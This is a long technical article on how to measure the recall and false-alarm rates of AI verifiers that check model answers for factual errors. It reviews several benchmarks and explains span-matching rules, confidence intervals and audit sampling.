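| Span, any overlap | marked spans that share a word with a flagged span ÷ all marked spans | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
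| Claim | wrong claims flagged ÷ all wrong claims | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Sentence | sentences with an error that the verifier flags ÷ all sentences with an error | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Whole answer | wrong answers flagged ÷ all wrong answers | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

The verifier's perfect sentence-level score is partly luck. It flagged the sentence about radioactivity, which does contain an error, but only because it wrongly objected to "radium" in that sentence. When the scored units are large, a false alarm can be counted as a detection even though the verifier missed the real error.

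Belikova and Rykov point out that the splitter determines the denominator of recall by claim, which looks stable here because the list of claims is fixed. If the splitter had left the wrong year and the wrong "only" in one claim, the answer would contain two wrong claims, one of which the verifier flagged, and recall would be 50%.

Recall measured per answer rises with the number of errors in each answer. If the verifier caught each error independently with 67% probability, it would flag 96% of answers that contain three errors (1 − 0.33³).

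This holds for a verifier that checks an answer piece by piece, but one that judges the whole text at once may do much worse. When Lin and colleagues planted errors in reviews of scientific papers, Llama 3.3 70B caught 63% of the wrong sentences when it judged sentences individually, but only 22% of the reviews with errors when it judged whole reviews. GPT-5.2 caught more of the reviews (89%) than of the sentences (73%), but its accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about seven in ten of the reviews without planted errors.

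### Deciding when two spans match

Spans also need a rule for what counts as a match, because a verifier and an annotator rarely choose exactly the same words. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) scores spans under both of the simplest rules, exact match and an overlap of at least one token. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of errors in answers that rely on software tools, uses a rule in between. It divides the length of the text two spans share by the length of all the text they cover, and the result must exceed 0.75. In the Curie answer, "in 1910" and "1910" share four of seven characters, or 0.57, so this rule would reject the match even though the verifier found the error.

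A strict matching rule can penalize a verifier for being precise. In an example from *Enoki* (2026), a system for detecting errors at several levels of detail, the only wrong word in a sentence is "Waze", but the annotator marked the whole sentence, all 118 characters. A verifier that flags only "Waze" gets no credit under exact match, almost none under character overlap, and full credit under containment.

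Such disagreements are common. Belikova and Rykov compared people's marks on the same model answers and found that in 22.3% of the pairs that differed, one person's spans lay inside the other's. But a containment score is easy to exploit. When they kept only one character from each marked span, those characters covered 3.1% of the marked text and still scored a perfect 1.0 on containment. They recommend reporting containment together with a measure of text overlap.

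The choice of matching rule affects a verifier's score more than its rank. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* scored verifiers in two ways, using a program that accepts any overlap between spans and a language model that decides which spans match. The two methods gave different scores but ranked the verifiers in much the same order. A builder can therefore pick the rule that fits the use. Any overlap is enough if a person will read every flagged sentence, but if a program will delete the flagged words, the boundaries matter and the builder should count words rather than spans.

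### Why one verifier scores both 0.498 and 75%

In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) show how far these scores diverge on a large benchmark. They combined six collections of model outputs in which people had marked the errors. The benchmark contains 6,461 examples from six tasks: open questions, questions about a supplied text, descriptions of structured data, biographies, summaries and translations. Each verifier also received reference material to check the output against.

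GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, reasoned before answering and had an F1 score of 0.691 for sentences. Its F1 score for spans, which Huang and Lane calculate word by word, was 0.498, but it flagged at least one word in 7,542 of the 10,066 marked spans (74.9%).

Three differences explain most of the gap between 0.498 and 74.9%:

- The F1 score also counts false alarms, while 74.9% is a recall.
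- The F1 score depends on boundaries. When GPT-5-mini flagged too much text around an error, its span was on average 23 words longer than the annotator's. When it flagged too little, its span was 31 words shorter.
- The F1 score gives each task equal weight, while the recall pools all the spans, so tasks with many marked errors dominate it.

A verifier's score can depend heavily on whether errors are counted by word or by sentence. In a one-sentence translation that contained an error, GPT-5-mini flagged a long stretch of text. Its word-level precision was 4% and its F1 score was 0.08, but its sentence-level F1 was 1.0 because it had flagged the only sentence.

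GPT-5-mini left 2,524 marked spans completely untouched. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4, a larger model from the same company, sort these into categories, and it judged 64% of them, about 1,615, to be labelling errors. Some of these were statements that the source supported, and others were stray fragments or duplicates. Removing them from the total raises recall to 89%:

7,542 ÷ (10,066 − 1,615) = 89%

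That figure is based on the assumptions that GPT-5.4 was right and that all 7,542 spans that GPT-5-mini touched were real errors. No expert checked GPT-5.4's judgments, and it may have excused misses that it would have made itself. Nobody reviewed the span labels either. The table shows how recall changes if these assumptions fail.

| Assumption | Recall |
|---|---|
| All the original labels are right. | 75% |
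| Half of the labelling errors that GPT-5.4 reported are real. | 81% |
| All of them are real. | 89% |
| All of them are real, and a fifth of the touched spans are labelling errors too. | 87% |

Including errors that neither the annotators nor GPT-5-mini noticed would lower the recall in every row. In all four figures, an error also counts as detected if the text the verifier flagged shares a single word with it, so a verifier that flagged every word would score 100%.

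About 900 of the untouched spans are real misses. GPT-5.4 classed roughly 350 of them as overgeneralisations, 280 as unsupported details, 180 as misattributions and 80 as subjective language. A typical overgeneralisation turns a single example into a general rule. Huang and Lane conclude that subtle departures from the source are the hardest to detect. The categories did not include wrong dates, numbers or names, so the breakdown does not show how often GPT-5-mini missed those.

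Huang and Lane found that reasoning before answering improved every model they tested. GPT-5-mini's F1 score for spans rose from 0.425 to 0.498, and the much smaller Qwen3 4B's rose from 0.298 to 0.442. They report that reasoning reduced both false alarms and misses, but their detailed results suggest that GPT-5-mini gained mainly in precision. Averaged over the benchmark's nine test sets, its precision rose from 0.41 to 0.49, while its recall rose only from 0.60 to 0.61.

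Even that small rise in recall is hard to interpret because of how the benchmark scores outputs without errors. Qwen3 4B's average F1 score on these outputs rose from 0.13 to 0.67 with reasoning. An error-free output can score above zero only if the benchmark assigns it a 1 when the verifier flags nothing, so the averages imply that Qwen3 4B wrongly flagged 87% of error-free outputs without reasoning and 33% with it. If the benchmark averages recall this way too, fewer false alarms would raise the reported recall even if the verifier found no additional errors. A builder can avoid this by dividing the number of errors detected across the whole test set by the total number of errors in it.

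### Recall and false alarms move together

A verifier can reach any recall by flagging more words. PsiloQA, a small detector that Huang and Lane also tested, found 99% of the wrong words in biographies, but its precision was only 24%. About 23% of the words were wrong, so flagging every word would have been almost as precise. Errors appeared in 96% of PsiloQA's training examples, so it learned to flag nearly every word.

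Many verifiers score each item, and the builder chooses a threshold above which the verifier flags an item as an error. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

An early method for adjusting this trade-off comes from Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024), in *GENAUDIT*. Their tool checks a summary against its source document. A model reads both and writes a corrected version of each sentence, and the words it removes or replaces count as flagged. The model assigns a probability to every word it writes, and a low probability suggests doubt. The tool uses those doubts to find more errors:

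1. It goes through the corrected sentence until it reaches a word whose probability is at or below the threshold.
2. It replaces that word with the model's next most likely choice and lets the model finish the sentence.
3. It keeps the change at that point and discards any later ones.
4. It continues from there to the end of the sentence.

A higher threshold means more flags, because more words score below it. Krishna and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 0.99 on summaries by eight language models, in which about 4% of the words were wrong. Recall rose from about 40% to 60%, while precision fell from 95% to 40%. For comparison, they calculated the effect of flagging extra words at random. The table converts their rates into counts for 10,000 words, of which 397 are wrong.

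| Setting | Wrong words flagged | Correct words flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra flags | 160 | 8 | 40% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Extra flags at random | 171 | 439 | 43% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Extra flags by threshold | 238 | 357 | 60% | 3.7% | 40% |

The last two settings each flag about 600 words, but the threshold finds 67 more wrong ones, so the model's uncertainty helps locate errors. Using it still produces between four and five false alarms for each additional wrong word found.

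The recall of 40% may be too high. The annotators saw the tool's suggestions first and then looked for errors it had missed, so the total excludes any error that neither found. In a separate test with planted errors and a limit of three minutes per summary, people found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it. The annotators had no such limit, but they probably missed some errors too.

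### What twenty errors can show

Lin and colleagues avoided that problem by testing verifiers on natural errors. Two experts read 1,161 real reviews of machine-learning papers, without seeing any verifier's output, and found errors in 20 of them (1.7%). Six verifiers then judged each review as a whole. The two tuned models had been trained on planted errors in reviews for a different conference.

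| Verifier | Errors found | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 20 | 3 of 1,141 | 85% | 0.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3 32B, tuned | 20 of 20 | 252 of 1,141 | 100% | 22.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19 of 20 | 337 of 1,141 | 95% | 29.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20 of 20 | 376 of 1,141 | 100% | 33.0% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 16 of 20 | 264 of 1,141 | 80% | 23.1% | 6% |
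| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 of 20 | 388 of 1,141 | 70% | 34.0% | 3% |

The tuned Qwen3 32B has higher recall than Claude Opus 4.7, but an editor using it would have to read 272 reviews to find 20 errors. With Claude, the editor would find 17 errors in the 20 reviews it flags. Finding three more errors therefore takes 252 more reviews, or 84 per error. That may be worthwhile if a missed error would do serious harm, and it is still far less work than reading all 1,161 reviews.

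Some of the tuned model's successes may also be luck. It flagged 22% of the reviews without errors, so it would probably have flagged about four of the 20 with errors even without detecting the errors. The published counts do not show whether it identified the sentence containing the error.

Lin and colleagues suggest using the tuned model as a first screen and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model. The second stage can only remove flags, so it cannot raise recall. If Claude judged the 272 reviews as it did in the full test, recall would drop back to 85%. The screen would save money by cutting Claude's reading by three quarters, but catching all 20 errors requires a second stage that recognises the three Claude missed.

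All of these recalls are uncertain because they depend on only 20 errors. The 1,141 correct reviews only help measure false alarms. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values, computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the measured recall p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of errors. For Claude it gives 69% to 101%, but recall can't exceed 100%. For the tuned Qwen3 32B it gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that detecting all 20 errors leaves no uncertainty about the model's recall.

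Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the usual formula for small tests. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With Claude's 17 of 20, the calculation is:

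(0.946 ± 0.184) ÷ 1.192 = 64% to 95%

If a verifier detects 20 of 20 errors, the Wilson interval for its recall is 84% to 100%. The Wilson interval also remains reliable on very small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated tests with 15 right-or-wrong items. The Wilson interval contained the true value 95.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data.

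Claude's interval overlaps with the tuned model's, but because both verifiers judged the same errors, the errors on which they disagreed give a better comparison. There were three such errors, and the tuned model caught them all. If the two verifiers were equally good at finding errors, three disagreements would all favour the same one in a quarter of such tests (2 × 0.5³). The data therefore do not establish that the tuned model has higher recall. It clearly raises more false alarms, though, with 252 against Claude's 3.

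Narrowing the interval requires a sample with many more errors. The table shows the interval around a measured recall of 85% at three sample sizes, and how many reviews experts would have to read to find that many errors at a prevalence of 1.7%.

| Errors in the test | 95% interval for recall | Reviews to read |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% to 95% | 1,161 |
| 100 | 77% to 91% | about 5,800 |
| 400 | 81% to 88% | about 23,000 |

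The Wilson interval assumes that the errors are independent. That is reasonable when each error comes from a different review, but less so when several come from one answer, because a verifier may find them equally easy or equally hard. A common correction divides the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per answer and ρ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how similar the verifier's results are within an answer. With 100 errors, four per answer and a ρ of 0.3, the test provides about as much information as 53 independent errors, and the interval widens from 77–91% to 73–92%. For small tests of this kind, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a statistical model that represents the groups explicitly. It was the only method in their comparison that stayed accurate at every sample size.

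The Wilson interval also does not work for F1 scores, because F1 is not a proportion of items. Bowyer and colleagues instead simulate many plausible sets of the four counts (errors found, errors missed, false alarms and correct passes), calculate F1 for each set, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

### Estimating recall when nobody knows the total

In daily use, there is no list of errors to score a verifier against. Users can measure its precision by checking what it flags, but measuring recall also requires knowing how many errors it missed in everything it passed. Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the standard solution, which is to check random samples of both the selected and the unselected items and scale up the results.

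Suppose a verifier has judged 10,000 claims and flagged 400. People check all 400 and find that 240 are really wrong, so precision is 60%. They then check a random 500 of the 9,600 unflagged claims and find 10 errors. The estimate takes three steps:

1. The share of unflagged claims that are wrong is 10 ÷ 500, or 2%.
2. The estimated number of misses is 2% of 9,600, or 192.
3. Recall is 240 ÷ (240 + 192), or about 56%.

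The audit also gives an estimate of error prevalence, which is 432 of 10,000, or 4.3%.

The builder can calculate the audit's uncertainty with a Wilson interval, which is 1.1% to 3.6% for 10 wrong claims in a sample of 500 unflagged ones. Those shares correspond to about 105 and 350 misses, or recall of 70% and 41%. The interval is 2.5 percentage points wide for the share of unflagged claims that are wrong but 29 points wide for recall, because the estimate counts each error in the sample as about 19 misses.

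People often overlook this step. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of the legal search industry, argues that vendors greatly exaggerate how accurately a sample can measure recall. It explains that a promised margin of "±5% at a 95% confidence level" just means a random sample of 385 documents. The example here uses 500 claims, and its margin for recall is still about 14 points either way.

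A smaller audit can badly overestimate recall. If 2% of unflagged claims are wrong, an audit of 50 will find no errors 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), giving an estimated recall of 100%. Webber notes that this gives people who evaluate their own systems a reason to keep the sample small. Reporting the interval makes the problem visible, as the table shows for the same 10,000 claims.

| Unflagged claims audited | Errors found | Estimated recall | 95% range |
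|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100% | 26% to 100% |
| 50 | 1 | 56% | 19% to 88% |
| 500 | 10 | 56% | 41% to 70% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 56% | 48% to 63% |

Small audits also overestimate recall on average. In an example Webber worked out, true recall was 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 selected and 100 unselected documents averaged 31%.

The ranges above treat the 240 correct flags as exact because people checked every flag. Checking only a sample of the flags would add a second source of uncertainty. Webber's preferred method accounts for both sources. It draws many plausible totals for the flagged errors and for the missed ones, calculates recall for each pair, and reports the middle 95% of the results. He found that using about 20% of the checks on selected items and 80% on unselected ones kept the range for recall close to its narrowest in most cases, though this split makes the estimate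 of precision less accurate.

An audit can be more efficient if the builder knows where misses are likely. For example, the builder could split the unflagged claims into those that scored just below the threshold and those that scored well below it. If the groups' error rates differ, sampling each group separately and adding up the estimated misses gives a narrower range than one overall sample of the same total size.

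When misses are rare, auditors' mistakes can greatly change the recall estimate. If they wrongly reject 1% of correct claims, about 5 of the 10 errors they report are not errors, and true recall is 71%, not 56%. If they overlook half of the real errors, 4% of the claims the verifier passed are wrong, and recall is 38%. A second person can recheck the 10 reported errors in a few minutes, but finding overlooked errors also means rechecking claims among the 490 that the auditors accepted. The auditors should not know which claims the verifier flagged, so the builder can mix some flagged claims into the sample. A language model related to the verifier would be a poor auditor.

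This estimate also leaves out errors that the splitter lost. To include them, auditors can sample sentences from the original answers, mark every error, and check whether the system flagged each one.

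## Recall measured on past and current models

The best-known evidence that language models miss errors comes from *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), which presented ReaLMistake, a set of 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B that experts had checked for errors. Kamoi and colleagues chose tasks on which these models often fail, then asked 12 language models whether each response contained an error.

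Two of the three tasks involved checking facts. In fine-grained fact verification, the generator received a sentence and a source text, and had to explain whether the source supported each piece of information in the sentence. In answerability classification, it received a question and had to object if the question contained a factual mistake, such as a wrong number or noun. The third task was writing math problems that met given requirements.

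The table shows how well some of the detectors judged GPT-4's responses on the two factual tasks. About 62% of these responses contained an error. The models' figures are averages over four prompts.

| Detector | Fact verification: recall | Fact verification: precision | Answerability: recall | Answerability: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 6.8% | 100% | 11.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 11.9% | 95.0% | 12.6% | 88.2% |
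| Claude 3 Opus | 38.6% | 78.2% | 26.4% | 74.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.2% | 62.4% | 79.3% | 65.2% |
| Flagging at random | 62.9% | 62.9% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Experts | 95.5% | 95.5% | 86.4% | 95.0% |

On fact verification, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was right every time it flagged a response, but it flagged only about 6 of the 88 wrong ones, a recall of about 7%. The experts' recall was 95.5%, but they were tested on only 35 responses per task, about 22 of them wrong, so the 95% interval is roughly 78% to 99%. Even the low end of that interval is far above GPT-4's recall.

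Llama 2 70B's high recall is of little use because its precision on fact verification was no better than random flagging. Its rates imply that it also flagged about 85% of the correct responses. Kamoi and colleagues found the same trade-off between precision and recall across the 12 models. Models rated higher on a public chatbot leaderboard had higher precision and lower recall.

The widely cited 6.8% is also GPT-4's recall on responses written by the same version of GPT-4. Its recall on Llama 2's responses to the same task was 25.8%. Claude 3 Opus showed the opposite pattern, with slightly lower recall on Llama 2's responses (32.6%) than on GPT-4's (38.6%), so Llama 2's errors were not simply easier to find. This contrast between the two verifiers was stronger on the answerability task. GPT-4 may have done worse on its own responses because it lacked the relevant knowledge, because it favors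 its own text, or both.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on average recall across all 12 models, but little effect on the strong models' recall. Listing the "error" option first raised the average by 16 points with one wording and 27 with another. Asking the model to detect errors, instead of asking whether the response was valid, raised it by 17 points.

Kamoi and colleagues also tried sampling five verdicts from one model, taking a majority vote of several models, and adding evaluation steps written by people. None of these improved detection. A majority vote could hardly have helped verifiers with such low recall, because it favors the more common verdict. If five verifiers each catch 12% of errors independently, a majority will flag a given error only 1.4% of the time.

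Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of ReaLMistake on models from 2025 or 2026, but other data show that strong models do not always have low recall. When *FRED* tested verifiers on Mishra and colleagues' data, every model, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, had higher recall than precision.

### Asking for a list of errors

In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked LLM verifiers to describe every error in a text. A verifier that only has to say whether a text contains an error can stop checking once the text seems sound. The paper's benchmark, FINAL, has 1,405 summaries, about 80% of which contain something the source document does not support. GPT-4o matched each verifier's descriptions with the known errors, and a human check found this matching reliable.

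Four large models from 2024 took the test, first answering directly and then reasoning step by step.

| Verifier | Recall, direct | Recall, with reasoning | Precision, direct | Precision, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 51% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 67% | 78% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49% | 54% | 46% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53% | 54% | 50% | 59% |

Reasoning more than doubled Claude's recall but lowered its precision somewhat. The same model can therefore look like a poor verifier or a fairly good one on the same summaries, depending on whether it reasons. Splitting the summary into single facts, as FActScore does, gave Claude a recall of 60%, so this test gives no reason to add that step.

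Claude's recall fell more, from 67% to 51%, when it first had to decide whether a summary contained any error and listed errors only if the answer was yes. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that all four models were more cautious when they had to give a single verdict. ReaLMistake also used single verdicts, which may partly explain GPT-4's low recall there.

The errors the models missed most often were true statements that the source did not contain. For example, one summary says the Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa2 landed on the asteroid Ryugu, while the source mentions only "an asteroid". To test whether the models' own knowledge caused such misses, annotators replaced the true details with similar false ones, such as another city. GPT-4o then caught 88.1% of the false details.

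This result matters when choosing between faithfulness and factual correctness as the goal. A builder who wants to stop false statements can tolerate a verifier that passes a true detail missing from the source, such as Ryugu. The same verifier has a serious weakness for a builder who needs every detail to come from the source, as in a summary of a patient's records, and a better-informed model might do worse.

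Peisakhovsky and colleagues took the summaries from an older dataset and had a language model suggest errors that the original annotators might have missed. Expert review of these suggestions raised the number of labeled errors from 1,627 to 2,131 and found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that the annotators had labeled correct. The new labels probably still omit some errors, so true recall may be lower than the figures in the table.

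### Verifiers that reject too much

By 2026, at least one test had found the opposite weakness. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models claims from a long report on 25 topics, each with the web page it cited, and asked whether the page supported the claim. The researchers had edited about 60% of the report's claims to plant errors such as wrong dates, numbers and names. Of the 624 pairs of claim and source, about 115 (18.4%) were labelled as supported and 509 as unsupported.

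The judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and all the confidence intervals overlapped. These scores measure how well a judge identifies supported claims, not errors. Likewise, the published "false negative rate" is the share of supported claims that a judge rejected, which is the false-alarm rate for someone trying to catch errors.

Recall for the unsupported claims follows from the published figures. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, rejected 47% of the 115 supported claims, so it passed 61 and rejected 54. Its F1 score of 0.649 then requires that it passed about 12 unsupported claims:

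0.649 = (2 × 61) ÷ (2 × 61 + 54 + 12)

It therefore flagged about 497 of the 509 unsupported claims (98%). The other rows come from the same kind of calculation, using the judge's published agreement with the labels for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Judge | F1 for supported claims | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | about 86% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | about 97% | about 32% |
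| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | about 98% | 47% |

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have nearly the same F1 score, but if 5% of claims were unsupported, about one in five of GPT-5.4-mini's flags would be correct, compared with one in ten of GPT-OSS-120B's. Cost did not predict accuracy, even though the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

The eight judges in Leung and colleagues' study rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors, which included wrong attributions, understated figures and mixtures of truth and falsehood. They rejected close to 100% of claims changed to say the opposite.

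Those rates probably overstate how well the judges noticed the planted details. About 82% of the claims lacked support although only 60% had been edited, so at least a fifth of the claims had some other problem. Some edited claims may have had such a problem too, and a judge that rejects many supported claims will also reject some edited ones for the wrong reason. Two of the eight judges had helped produce the labels, though a person reviewed every label. All the claims came from a single report, so results could differ for other writing.

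### Finding the exact words

Scores for exact spans can also be misleadingly high. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors in *SIRIN*, a toolkit for comparing them. They used PsiloQA, the dataset behind the small detector that flagged nearly everything in SHAM-Bench, and scored every character of an answer as right or wrong.

| Verifier | F1 for wrong characters |
|---|---|
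| Qwen3 4B, trained on labelled spans | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no training | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, no training | 0.0% |

Training turned Qwen3 4B, a small model that could not do the task at all, into the best of the group. Before training, its average precision was 51.3%. A detector that cannot tell wrong text from right has an average precision equal to the share of text that is wrong, so about half of the characters in this test seem to be wrong. Flagging every character would then give an F1 score of about 68%, only a few points below GPT-5.4-mini. Parchiev and colleagues do not report recall or false-alarm rates for spans, so the size of the real advantage is unclear.

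In another of their experiments, which was closer to ordinary use, an open Qwen model answered questions about a user's past conversations, and GPT-5.4-mini checked each answer against the notes the system had retrieved. With the threshold set to hold back 20% of answers, the share of unfaithful answers fell from 20.2% to 12.1%. If both figures are shares of the answers that users would see, the verifier stopped about 52% of the unfaithful answers and 12% of the faithful ones.

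### The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard

LLM-AggreFact is a public leaderboard that ranks verifiers by how accurately they check claims against a supplied document. It uses 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets, and the score is balanced accuracy with each dataset weighted equally. In mid-November 2026, the top five published systems scored between 78.5% and 79.5%. All five are "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. Several companies released models of this type in 2026.

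In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for a system that their company sells. The 95% interval, from 78.5% to 80.5%, includes the best published score, so the two scores are level. GauntletScore sends the parts of each claim to two decision models, Readers A and B. It also uses Reader C, a general-purpose frontier model, unless the first two are both confident that the document supports the claim. Evidence against a claim counts only if two readers agree.

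Balanced accuracy doesn't show how many errors each system finds, but Hobbs and Hinson also published the underlying rates. The table compares GauntletScore with Reader A alone, averaged across all 11 datasets and on five of them.

| Dataset | GauntletScore: recall | GauntletScore: false-alarm rate | Reader A: recall | Reader A: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 77% | 18% | 67% | 11% |
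| AggreFact-CNN (summaries of news articles) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 3% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum (summaries of dialogue) | 58% | 9% | 47% | 2% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 60% | 40% | 51% | 30% |
| RAGTruth (text based on supplied documents) | 91% | 15% | 79% | 7% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences and their sources) | 93% | 29% | 83% | 12% |

The AggreFact-CNN row is the most relevant to fine-grained errors. Hobbs and Hinson describe its typical case as a multi-sentence summary that is mostly right but has one wrong detail. Reader A, which judged each summary whole, caught 21 of the 57 wrong summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, and more than half of the 15 verdicts it corrected depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. The additional errors it caught were mostly swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, and a writer whom the article never named. AI agents sorted these errors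 by type, and no person checked their work.

The intervals are wide because there were only 57 errors, ranging from 45% to 70% for GauntletScore and from 26% to 50% for Reader A. Still, GauntletScore, which performs as well as the best system on the leaderboard, missed about four in ten of these summaries even though it had access to the article.

GauntletScore includes a simple rule that compares the figures in a claim with those in the document. In the cases this rule decided, it caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones, perhaps because a correct summary can round or convert a figure. A mismatch in numbers is therefore a better reason to recheck a claim than to reject it.

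GauntletScore's high recall on RAGTruth also comes with a low precision of 34%. Only 7.8% of the claims are unsupported, so a false-alarm rate of 15% produces about 2,280 false alarms alongside 1,152 correct flags.

Most of the gain over Reader A may come from adding Reader C, a stronger model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Reader C alone had a recall of 79.5% and a false-alarm rate of 20.3%, compared with 77.5% and 17.5% for the whole GauntletScore system. The difference in balanced accuracy was not statistically significant. However, GauntletScore records the evidence for each verdict, which a single answer from Reader C would not provide.

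### What OpenAI reports about its graders

AI companies use verifiers to measure their own models, so the error rates they publish depend on those verifiers' recall. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that extracts claims from ChatGPT answers and looks for errors. People judged some of the same claims independently and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

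That agreement rate is little help in estimating recall. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows errors in 4.5% to 12.9% of claims, depending on the model. If the claims in the human check were similar, the grader flagged at most 12.9% of them. Since people and the grader disagreed on 25% of the claims, people must have rejected at least another 12.1% that the grader passed. At least about half of the disagreements would then be possible misses.

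This is hard to reconcile with a grader that finds more errors than people do. The human check may have contained an unusually large share of flagged claims, but OpenAI does not explain how it chose the claims to check. It also does not report how often the grader and the human reviewers were each right when they disagreed.

A grader's misses can distort comparisons between models as well as the error rates themselves. OpenAI measured an error rate of 12.7% for o3 and 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, a fall of 65%. Suppose the grader raised no false alarms, and caught 80% of o3's errors but only 60% of gpt-5-thinking's because the newer model's mistakes were harder to see. The true rates would then be 15.9% and 7.5%, a fall of 53%. False alarms would have the opposite effect on the measured rates, making them too high.

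For a second set of tests, OpenAI used o3 as the grader. It listed the claims in a response, then checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. Each batch included the original question and the full response. In Niwa and colleagues' test, that kind of context made small open models too lenient. Stronger models were less affected, but OpenAI doesn't report how often this grader agreed with humans.

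OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, partly because it made more claims per response. In that section, OpenAI does not report how well its automated factuality grader agrees with people. Elsewhere in the card, it reports recall for a different automated judge, which looks for misaligned behaviour by coding agents. That judge flagged 97.6% of the serious cases in a set of 21 real transcripts, over ten runs each. A similar figure for the factuality grader would make the published error rates much easier to interpret.

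### What has improved since 2024

The table combines these results with two from earlier sections. "About" marks a rate calculated from other published figures. The rows are in date order and are not a ranking, because the conditions differ.

| Study and date | Verifier | Origin of errors | Evidence supplied | Unit | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamoi and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Made by GPT-4 on tasks chosen to provoke them | Source text | Whole response | 7% | 0% |
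| OpenAI, August 2025 | Grader with web access | Natural, ChatGPT answers | Web search | Claim | Not reported | Not reported |
| Peisakhovsky and colleagues, September 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | Natural, summaries | Source document | Single error | 67% | Not reported |
| Huang and Lane, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | Natural, six tasks | Reference material | Span, any overlap | 75% | Not reported |
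| Valjakka and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Natural, short questions | Correct answer | Whole answer | 88% | 15% |
| Leung and colleagues, July 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini | Mostly planted | Cited web page | Claim | About 86% | 18% |
| Parchiev and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini | Model answers in PsiloQA | Source passage | Character | Not reported | Not reported |
| Parchiev and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini | Natural, questions about past conversations | Retrieved notes | Whole answer | About 52% | About 12% |
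| Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026 | GauntletScore | Mostly natural, 11 datasets | Supplied document | Claim or summary | 77% | 18% |
| Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026 | GauntletScore | Natural, AggreFact-CNN | News article | Whole summary | 58% | 5% |

GPT-4 missed nearly all errors in 2024, but verifiers given good evidence can now catch more. Some combine high recall with few false alarms, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in Lin and colleagues' test on reviews of scientific papers. Comparisons within a single study give the clearest evidence of what helps. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall jumped when it reasoned before answering.

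Progress on detecting single wrong details is less clear. On AggreFact-CNN, the six published systems with the highest overall averages have balanced accuracies between 63.9% and 67.8%, while FactCG, a small checker from 2025, scores 70.1%. Balanced accuracy doesn't measure recall alone, so FactCG may not have higher recall, but the newer models' lead on the leaderboard comes from other datasets. Bai and colleagues also found that GPT-5 still struggled to identify fine-grained types of error.

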